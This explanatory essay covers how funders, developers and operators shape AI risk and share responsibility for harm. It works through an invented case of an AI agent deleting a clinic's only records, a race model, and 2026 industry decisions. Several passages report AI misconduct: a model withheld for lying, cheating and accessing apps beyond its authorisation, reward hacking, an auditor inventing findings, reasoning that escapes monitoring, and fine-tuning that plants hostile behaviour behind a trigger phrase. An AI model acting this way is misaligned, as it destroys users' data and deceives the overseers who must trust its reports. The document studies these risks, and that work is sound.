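# How human decisions shape the risks of AI systems, and how accidents and harms are attributed

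## Who makes the decisions, and what being responsible means

Several human decisions usually contribute to an accident with an AI system. Someone paid for the system and wanted it by a certain date, someone else chose how to train it, and others decided what it could access and who would monitor it. Researchers study how these decisions raise or lower the chance of harm. After harm occurs, investigators, philosophers and courts have to divide responsibility among people who may never have met.

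Take an invented case. A software company keeps patient records for dental clinics, and its storage is nearly full. One evening an engineer tells the company's AI agent, a program that carries out tasks largely on its own, to free some space. The agent finds a large folder labelled "old", treats it as leftovers and deletes it. The folder held six years of one clinic's records, and no other copy exists. At least seven people or groups had a hand in the loss:

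- an investor, who promised the agent's developer more money if it released the product by June
- the developer's designers, who gave the agent points in training for finished tasks and took none away for damage
- the developer's release manager, who approved the agent after tests on practice files that nobody needed
- engineers at the storage supplier, whose delete command asks for no confirmation
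- a clerk, who labelled the folder "old" years before
- the operations manager, who gave the agent the right to delete anything in storage a week after she had paused the backups to save money, against a colleague's advice
- the engineer on duty, who wrote the request and was supposed to watch the agent while answering customers' calls

### From funding to use

A funder is anyone who pays for AI work and can attach conditions to the money. Funders decide how much a developer can spend and often how fast it must move. Much of the money goes on compute, the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. Funders make the first decisions and have the least information, because the system doesn't exist yet. They can judge the plan and the team's record, but not the system itself.

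The developer is the organisation that designs and trains the model. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules written by a programmer. A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Designers pick the data, the size of the model and the compute, but they can't tell from these choices what the model will do. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) call such systems under-specified, meaning that they reach goals without explicit instructions for doing so, which makes their outputs harder to foresee than those of ordinary software.

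Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material to shape how the model behaves. Designers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards whatever behaviour earned reward. Sometimes a model earns the reward in a way the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent that scores points for freeing disk space may learn to delete any large folder, and the designers can't tell from the score alone why it is rising.

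Testers then choose what to try, and managers choose which results would stop a release. Much of the testing happens in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment meant to keep the model's mistakes away from real systems. Testers learn how the model behaves under those conditions and have to guess how it will behave under others. *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale AI risks (Critch and Russell, 2023), gives the fictional example of an advice chatbot that does well in six months of trials. The trials never recruited whole groups of friends. After release, friends who have all received the same advice from the chatbot take it far more seriously, and they leave jobs and courses together.

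At release, managers at the developer decide who gets the model, with which default settings and warnings. After that, much of the relevant knowledge is held by the operator, the organisation that puts the model to use (often called the "deployer" in laws). The operator may turn the model into an agent by giving it tools, such as a command line, and letting it act over many steps with little human direction. The operator also sets permissions and supervision, and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's request. It may also rely on suppliers, third parties whose software, data or cloud service becomes part of the system. In the dental case, the operations manager knew that the backups were off, which nobody at the developer could have known. She could not see how the designers had assigned rewards, and the engineer on duty had only a few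 seconds and the information on a screen.

Safety engineers would say the problem began before the evening of the deletion, when the agent got permission to delete data from a store without backups. That created a hazard, which is a state of a system from which harm can follow. The deletion itself was an accident, an event that causes harm nobody intended, and it took seconds. "Incident" is a broader term for any event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, whether or not anyone intended it. It would include the same deletion if it had been stopped just in time, and also a fraud that used a cloned voice.

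### Four senses of "responsible"

Several of the people on the list could give different answers about who was responsible for the lost records and all be right, because "responsible" has more than one meaning. Porter and colleagues, who are philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists at the University of York, distinguish four meanings, adapting a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. They start from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", where the actor may be a person, an institution or an AI system.

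Causal responsibility means having been a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The agent's command, its deletion rights, the missing confirmation step and the missing backup together suffice for the loss, and if any one of them were removed, the rest would not. The clerk's label is also a cause if the agent would have left a folder with another name alone. Philosophers have proposed ways to weigh causes against each other, but Porter and colleagues leave that question open.

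Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The engineer on duty had the task of watching the agent. Porter and colleagues give four criteria for judging whether he should have been given that role: it should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with his other duties. He had to answer the telephone while watching a program that can delete a folder in two seconds, so his role failed at least the last two criteria.

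Legal responsibility, or liability, means owing compensation or facing punishment. To win a negligence claim in a common-law country, the injured party must show that the other side owed a duty of care, broke it, and so caused a harm within the scope of that duty. Crimes usually require a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. Statutes such as the EU's AI Act add further duties. The dental clinic would probably claim under its contract with the software company. The law treats the company as a person, so it might well have to pay even if none of its directors knew about the agent.

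Moral responsibility involves both attributability and accountability. An outcome is attributable to a person who helped cause it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen it. That person is also accountable, meaning it is fair to blame her, if she fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. The operations manager meets every condition and deserves much of the blame, because she gave the permission freely and had heard the warning about the backups. The clerk helped cause the outcome but is not morally responsible for it, having had no way to foresee it. The engineer held a role that he could hardly fill, and the company pays for the harm.

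Porter and colleagues treat causing a harm as necessary but not sufficient for both liability and moral responsibility. Vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for an employee's wrong, is hard to reconcile with the claim that causing the harm is necessary. Investigators can look for causes more freely if finding that someone caused a harm is separate from finding that they deserve blame for it. NHS England, which runs the English health service, has advised its incident investigators to avoid the word "cause" altogether because of its association with blame.

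An AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but on Porter and colleagues' account it can't have legal or moral duties, because no legal system treats it as a person and because it cannot choose not to act as it does. The second reason is more open to dispute. Porter and colleagues assume it, yet an agent that sometimes asks before deleting and sometimes doesn't looks, from outside, rather like something that chooses. If they are right, saying "the agent did it" only identifies a cause, and investigators still have to look to people and institutions to decide who should pay and who is to blame. They may not always find someone who fits, a problem that philosophers call the responsibility gap.

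Porter and colleagues work through the example of a fatal collision at sea. A crewless cargo ship loses contact with its remote operator on shore, salt covers its cameras, and its AI system fails to identify a crewed ship in time. The operator's job was to steer clear, but they could not send a signal, so that failure is not morally attributable to them. A failure to raise the alarm might be, and Porter and colleagues assess it separately. The ship's owner could have kept the cameras clean and could probably have foreseen the effects of neglecting them, so the collision itself is plausibly attributable to the owner.

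Surveys can combine these senses of responsibility. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 AI experts, over three rounds, how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing 24 risks. Funders were not among the seven. On a five-point scale, the median ratings for developers of general-purpose models, and for governments, regulators and standards bodies, were 4 or 5 for most risks. The affected public, whom the experts judged to be among the most vulnerable, mostly got 2 or 3. But the rating combined obligation, capability and causal influence in one number. A high score for developers could mean that they cause the harm, that they are best placed to prevent it, or that they ought to try to prevent it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and call the disagreement over responsibility largely normative. More data would not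 settle whether a supplier of computing power should answer for harms that arise among many interacting AI systems.

### Sorting risks by their source

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, contains 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. Its causal taxonomy classifies each risk by entity (whether a human's or an AI system's decision or action causes it), intent (whether it is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal) and timing (whether it occurs before or after deployment). Each heading has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases.

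About 86% of the risks were described in enough detail to classify. In the March 2026 version, AI systems account for 42% of risks, humans for 38%, and "other" for 21%. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%. About 62% of risks arise after deployment and 13% before it.

These are shares of the risks that authors have written down, not shares of harm. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as it was originally worded and did not record its likelihood or severity. A framework that lists a dozen kinds of faulty output and one kind of reckless management therefore raises the share of risks attributed to AI without any change in actual harm.

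Reports of real incidents give a different picture. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that applies the same scheme to 1,600 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection. The Initiative's *incident overview* classes about half of the incidents as intentional and only 2% as pre-deployment. In its *incident timeline*, the share classed as "human" rises every year from 2021 to 2025, as does the share involving fraud and scams. "Human" in these data therefore often seems to mean a person who misused a tool, such as a swindler with a deepfake, and seldom the tool's designers or managers. The 2% figure can also exclude incidents that began with decisions made before deployment, because the Repository defines timing by when the risk occurs. A deletion by a system in use counts as post-deployment even if bad training caused it.

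A language model codes the tracker's incidents from voluntary reports of uneven quality. In a pilot check reported in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two human reviewers coded ten incidents separately and then settled their differences. On the causal headings, all eight models tested matched the settled answers more often than the reviewers' initial answers matched each other. This is reassuring about the models, but the reviewers' initial disagreement suggests that the headings may be hard to apply consistently.

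Critch and Russell classify the risks of society-wide harm from AI by accountability. They ask whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. They arrange these questions in a decision tree, modeled on the fault trees that safety engineers use, so that every case falls into a category.

| Question, in order | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
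| Do the creators expect a major impact on society? | "Bigger than expected" |
| Do they expect a substantial risk to society? | "Worse than expected" |
| Do they intend harm? | Wilful indifference |
| Do they act for a state? | Criminal weaponisation (if yes, state weaponisation) |

Their example of diffusion is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, although no single firm had built the system that failed.

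Two of Critch and Russell's fictional stories show that the label "caused by AI" leaves out what people knew and what they did about it. In one, an email assistant learns from positive feedback whenever a user sends a reply it drafted. Drafts that make users nervous about giving offence get more of that feedback, and over several years a large part of the population grows anxious and distrustful. Nobody designed the assistant to do this, and its creators wish they had asked users how they felt. In the other, a company's automated testing system finds that the company gains users by getting them to create problems for one another that only its tools can solve. Employees complain, but the strategy is profitable and the company continues it. Critch and Russell classify the first story as "worse than expected" and the second as wilful indifference. Someone classifying these cases by looking only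 at the machines could label both "AI".

The tree also has a gap, because most of its questions concern a technology's creators. It would hardly cover the operations manager at the dental software company, who did not create any technology.

The deletion would most likely be classified under the MIT headings as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. All three labels are accurate, but they leave out all seven people. Slattery and colleagues say that the split between human and AI simplifies cases in which the two interact. In describing AI systems that pursue their own goals, they also note that humans may introduce such behaviour during design.

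*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a more detailed scheme, which aviation investigators use to classify causes at four levels: the unsafe act, the preconditions for it, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. In the dental case, the deletion is the unsafe act and the clerk's misleading label is a precondition. Leaving one busy engineer to watch the agent is unsafe supervision, and pausing the backups to save money is an organisational influence. The investor worked for neither the operator nor the developer, so her June deadline is hard to place at any level.

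## How funding, deadlines and competition change risk

Funders mostly affect risk indirectly, by making some choices easier for other people and some harder. The investor in the dental case didn't work on the agent herself, but her money came with a June deadline, and the developer's staff decided what to give up to meet it.

Money affects which research gets done. A developer can assign its researchers to make the next model more capable or to work on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to safety-related projects such as alignment. A company that had promised its investors a new model by Christmas would have found it very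 hard to move that many people.

Deadlines affect how much time and staff testing gets. Much of the testing comes late in a project, so if earlier work overruns and the deadline stays fixed, testers have less time. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations often make up such a shortfall by reducing their safety margins. One of their examples is the submarine USS Scorpion. The US Navy dropped safety-critical work from its overhaul to get it back to sea sooner, and it became the only submarine lost in an accident since the Navy began its special programme for checking hulls.

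Funders can also influence who has the power to stop a release. A tester who finds a serious fault can report it, but the release goes ahead unless someone with authority acts on the report. Kroll and colleagues' list of hazards in AI companies includes safety reviews without a veto and staff targets that reward releases and growth. An investor can change who is able to stop a release by appointing a director, writing safety conditions into a contract, or paying only for growth.

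The share of AI spending that goes on safety would be a useful measure of these priorities, but the best figures for 2026 don't yield one:

- Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the contractual payments that Anthropic owes in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 at $70.7 billion, out of roughly $900 billion over a longer period. Nearly all of the total is for compute and infrastructure, which serve safety research as well as everything else.
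- The 100 employees are people who changed jobs. The number leaves out those who already worked on safety, and it doesn't include anyone's pay or compute.
- Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to risks. He counts studying them, addressing them and informing the public.

Nobody can calculate what percentage of an AI company's spending goes to safety. Even a company that published its full accounts would have to decide what counts as safety. For example, protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft prevents misuse, but it also protects the company's most valuable property.

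### A model of the race

Competition can lead developers to cut safety even if all of them would prefer not to. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show how with a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
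- *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If it is large, a team gains little by skimping on precautions.
- *s* is the safety a team keeps, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

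Suppose two teams, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, both keep safety at 0.8, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, because its AI has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, so it gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases disaster is now 0.01 more likely, so it loses 0.005. The team benefits overall, and the other team has the same reason to cut its safety. At a safety of 0.3, the same cut would gain only 0.003 and still lose 0.005, so both teams would raise their safety instead. The gain and loss are equal at a safety of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

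The general result for teams without information is *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or full safety if that comes to 1 or more.

Although both teams have given up safety, each still wins half the time, as it would if both had kept full safety, and the value of the race to each has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. But if only one team returned to full safety, it would win just one race in eight.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

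| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but not when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and so does a larger *µ*, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking.

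Less intuitively, the teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own. If everyone's capability is public, the leader keeps a safety level of only its lead divided by the enmity, *e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a team that leads by 0.1 keeps a safety level of 0.1. The model does not include doubts about how careful a rival is, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements need.

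Several of the model's assumptions are open to objection. One is that every precaution slows a team down. Commenters in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, replied that developers need some safety just to make an AI that works in the real world. This seems right for faults that customers notice, such as an agent deleting their files, but less so for rare or hidden faults. One commenter also wanted the model to include a government regulator that could make cutting safety more expensive.

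Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which being careful gives a company an advantage. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is real, and that a company leading by example also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off, because rivals copy the speed as well as the practices and Anthropic's own standard is still "woefully inadequate". The recruitment effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is Amodei's own experience, and nobody has measured it against the opposing competitive pressure.

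The model also allows only one race, with one winner, while real developers release one system after another and can learn from a failure. But a team in the model loses everything in a disaster, whereas a real company may pay for only part of the harm it causes and so has more reason to gamble. The percentages are therefore not forecasts. The model does show that people can end up in a dangerous race even if none of them is reckless or misinformed.

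### Challenger and the 737 MAX

Armstrong and colleagues treat each team as a single decision-maker, but in real organisations the people who see a danger are often not the ones who set the deadline. Kroll and colleagues describe two disasters in which this division mattered.

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the weakness, but the organisations never combined what those people knew. A few engineers warned repeatedly that launching below the rockets' design temperature would raise the risk, but pressure at both NASA and the contractor overrode their warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose study Kroll and colleagues rely on, called the underlying habit the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a fault because it has not yet caused visible harm.

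According to Kroll and colleagues, commercial pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX 8 airliner. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence of its safety. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots were never told about. Fatal crashes followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

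An AI developer that offers good results on a standard test as proof of safety in use closely parallels the Boeing case, because it assumes that results from one setting will hold in another. Kroll and colleagues think this is common. The parallel with Challenger is looser, because AI testers seldom have anything as definite as the temperature limit that NASA's engineers could cite. The testers' warnings are therefore easier to dismiss, but a manager who overrules them isn't always ignoring a known danger. Kroll and colleagues don't count how many AI companies deny their safety staff a veto, and at least one large developer has since withheld a model on safety grounds.

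The cases also include only projects that ended badly. Many other projects run late and cut their safety margins without causing harm. Kroll and colleagues can show how schedule pressure leads to harm but not how often it does.

Kroll and colleagues describe a remedy that software companies already use. Engineers responsible for keeping a large online service running agree with management in advance on how much failure is tolerable. If the service exceeds that limit, the company postpones new features. Leaders can usually overrule the limit, but they have to explain themselves afterwards. This works partly because an outage costs the company money. Where caution is against a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues expect that the commitment to it will have to come from outside, for example through regulation.

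### Decisions about pace in 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and two more models, Sol and Luna, later that month. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes this pace as "breakneck". The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but on 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and one of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

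So test results can stop a release even in a close race, though stopping this one probably set OpenAI back only moderately. The company already had a weeks-old model on the market, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.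 The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much a 14-day wait by Anthropic would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the wait. The delay would be longer if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, because it applies again to each new model. Lifland's median estimate is that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

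These estimates measure lost speed, not what Anthropic does with the six weeks. Better security could be worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrive on nearly the same day, but that benefit is hard to check from outside. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later training stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects to the scale of the plan. In his analogy, he had wanted the car to stop, and 14 days amounts to slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

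Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Many others in the industry also see pressure to keep going. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

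An agreement would be the natural solution, just as both teams in the race model would gain from a binding promise of full safety. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* that when Amodei called for a general slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within the day. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already disagreed.

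Less than a week later, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the plaintiffs treat public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders as an unlawful agreement among competitors. Antitrust law is meant to stop companies from jointly holding back products, and it has no obvious exception for doing so out of caution. Chief executives who endorse the same essay haven't necessarily made an agreement, but the suit gives their lawyers a reason to keep them from going further. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work needn't wait for one.

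### Who controls the pace at Anthropic

Shareholders don't normally vote on when a training run begins. Executives decide, and directors can replace the executives, so much depends on who elects the directors. Anthropic set out its arrangements in the *Form S-1* (2026) that it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and Zinner describe the main holders:

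| Holder | Shares | Say over the seven directors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven co-founders, through a joint company | One Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote | Enough to elect three |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | One Class T share | Elects four |
| Public investors | Class A shares, with at most 49.9% of the general vote | Too little to elect any against the founders |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners | Class N shares | None, except where the law requires a vote |

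The trust's share gives it no claim on profits, and existing trustees choose new trustees. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the joint company for 90 days. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which he sees as serving good governance more than AI safety.

Funders had slightly more say before the listing, when holders of preferred shares elected one of Anthropic's seven directors (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). People familiar with the plans told The Information that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). This makes it easier for Amodei to delay a model over shareholders' objections, and would make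 it just as easy for him to rush one.

Funders without votes can affect the pace through contracts. The chipmaker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, so some of the money depended on how fast the computing capacity grew. Suppliers also have rights if Anthropic fails to pay its rent. Zinner found no evidence that any of them had used such rights to put pressure on the company. The $70.7 billion falls due even if a model is late. But Mowshowitz puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion before the listing, so the bills can't have been pressing in November.

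Google's position is unusual because it develops rival models and owns about 13% of Anthropic. In the race model, the stake should lower Google's enmity, since Google would share in Anthropic's success.

The government can overrule all of them. In June 2026, Parekh writes, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days.

### Should funders answer for the harm?

Porter and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility, such as foresight and a real alternative, can apply to a funder as well as to an engineer. The investor in the dental case chose the June deadline and could have tied the money to a test result instead. She could have known that people in a hurry test less, even without understanding the agent. Buyers of Anthropic's shares had a written warning, because the filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Funders also share the profits from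 a fast release, so it seems unfair to leave the losses entirely to others.

The case against holding funders responsible is largely that they are too far removed from the harm. Foreseeing that a rushed product may have faults is very different from foreseeing that a clinic will lose six years of records. The investor didn't know the backups were missing, and the operations manager, who did know, gave the agent its deletion rights anyway. Many funders also have no influence over the companies they fund. According to Anthropic's filing, buyers of Class A shares will generally be unable to affect any vote, and someone with ten of those shares can't reasonably be held responsible for a training schedule. Another concern is that if asking questions and setting conditions made funders responsible, some would invest without doing either.

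Funders sometimes also argue that the developer would have found the money elsewhere. That may be true, and it limits what one refusal could achieve, but every funder of a popular company could say the same, and then none would be responsible. Having no vote excuses a small shareholder more than it excuses Amazon or Google, which invested enough to negotiate the terms.

Blaming a funder is easiest to justify when she imposed a condition that cut into testing after being told of the danger. The dental investor's condition did cut into testing, but how much blame she deserves depends on whether anyone at the developer told her about the danger of a June release, and on how she replied.

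## How compute and training settings change behaviour

After a funder pays for the compute, the developer decides how to use it. Its designers also choose the training settings: the data, rewards, mix of tasks and length of training. Researchers can study these choices more directly than they can study a deadline, because they can train two models that differ in one setting and compare their behaviour.

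### Three decisions about compute

The developer decides how much compute to use for training. Training with more compute usually makes a model more capable, and this helps everyone who uses the model, including people who intend harm. Some laws therefore place duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of compute.

The operator, or sometimes the user, decides how much compute a model may use on one task, including how long it can reason, how many steps it can take and how often it can try again. Suppose an agent breaks into a system in 2% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A tester who stopped after ten attempts would probably have seen no successes. Real attempts are not fully independent, since an agent that lacks a fact it needs will keep failing, but more compute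 still makes rare successes more likely.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts and colleagues (2026) tested separately the effects of newer models and larger budgets of tokens (words or pieces of words). They had AI agents attack a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to conquer and has no active defenders. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (2024) completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Models have become much stronger since, so the step counts are out of date. But anyone can buy more tokens without any technical skill, and a safety test with a small budget is weak evidence of what the same model can do with a large one.

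Developers and operators also decide how much compute to use for checking models. One method is to use an AI auditor to test another model for hidden behaviours. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to do this. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms. A small model can therefore work well as an auditor, but the first two ways of rewarding it failed because it learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. A third method worked better. A judge compared two investigations of the same model, and the auditor also trained on models without hidden behaviours.

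Reading a model's written reasoning is another common check, but it may be getting less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team, which the update describes, is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. A developer that trains a stronger model may have to spend more on checking it to notice as much as before.

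### Keeping knowledge out of the data

A model learns most of its facts in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether designers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the pretraining data. Such filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 550 billion tokens each. A filter searched every document for terms that often appear in texts about dangerous biology. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version, used in the last phase of training, had a small classifier check the flagged documents and kept those it rated harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

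The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about dangerous biology, and the researchers found no loss in other subjects. When the researchers retrained the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed, the models still lacked much of the knowledge after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Other researchers had usually been able to undo safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps.

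That is a large improvement, though 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker. The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Finding good text to retrain on may be harder, since the dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues borrowed cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering did not stop models from answering questions about a relevant biology paper when O'Brien and colleagues put its abstract in the prompt. An agent with a search tool may be able to find such a paper on its own, so the effect of the designers' filtering can depend on which tools the operator provides. Circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material, worked better when the abstract was in the prompt. But none of the researchers' defences held when they both retrained the model and gave it the text.

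Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, comes from a few documents, while a model can be rude or go along with a harmful request without any precise knowledge. Anthropic has also studied a less drastic option, storing dual-use knowledge in separate modules of the model that the developer can switch on or off.

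### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of task can change how it behaves on very different ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When they then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. For instance, the fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humans.

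Fine-tuning did not have this effect when the code was secure, or when the code had the same flaws but the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the change. It seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant, which deceives its users in the harmful version. In another version, the code was flawed only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave hostile answers when a question contained the phrase and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have approved it.

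Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports, in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that reinforcement learning could also cause it, and that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it.

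The misalignment is broad, but some questions bring out far more of it than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to avoid it by changing the learning schedule, but they found no version that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. However, they could partly predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning by using its internal activity on the test questions beforehand.

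These experiments measured models' answers to questions, not damage done by agents. Nearly all the training examples were bad, which is rare in data companies collect for ordinary purposes. A company that fine-tunes a model on good data with a few errors faces much less risk, but it should still test the model on subjects the data didn't cover.

### Rewards for cheating

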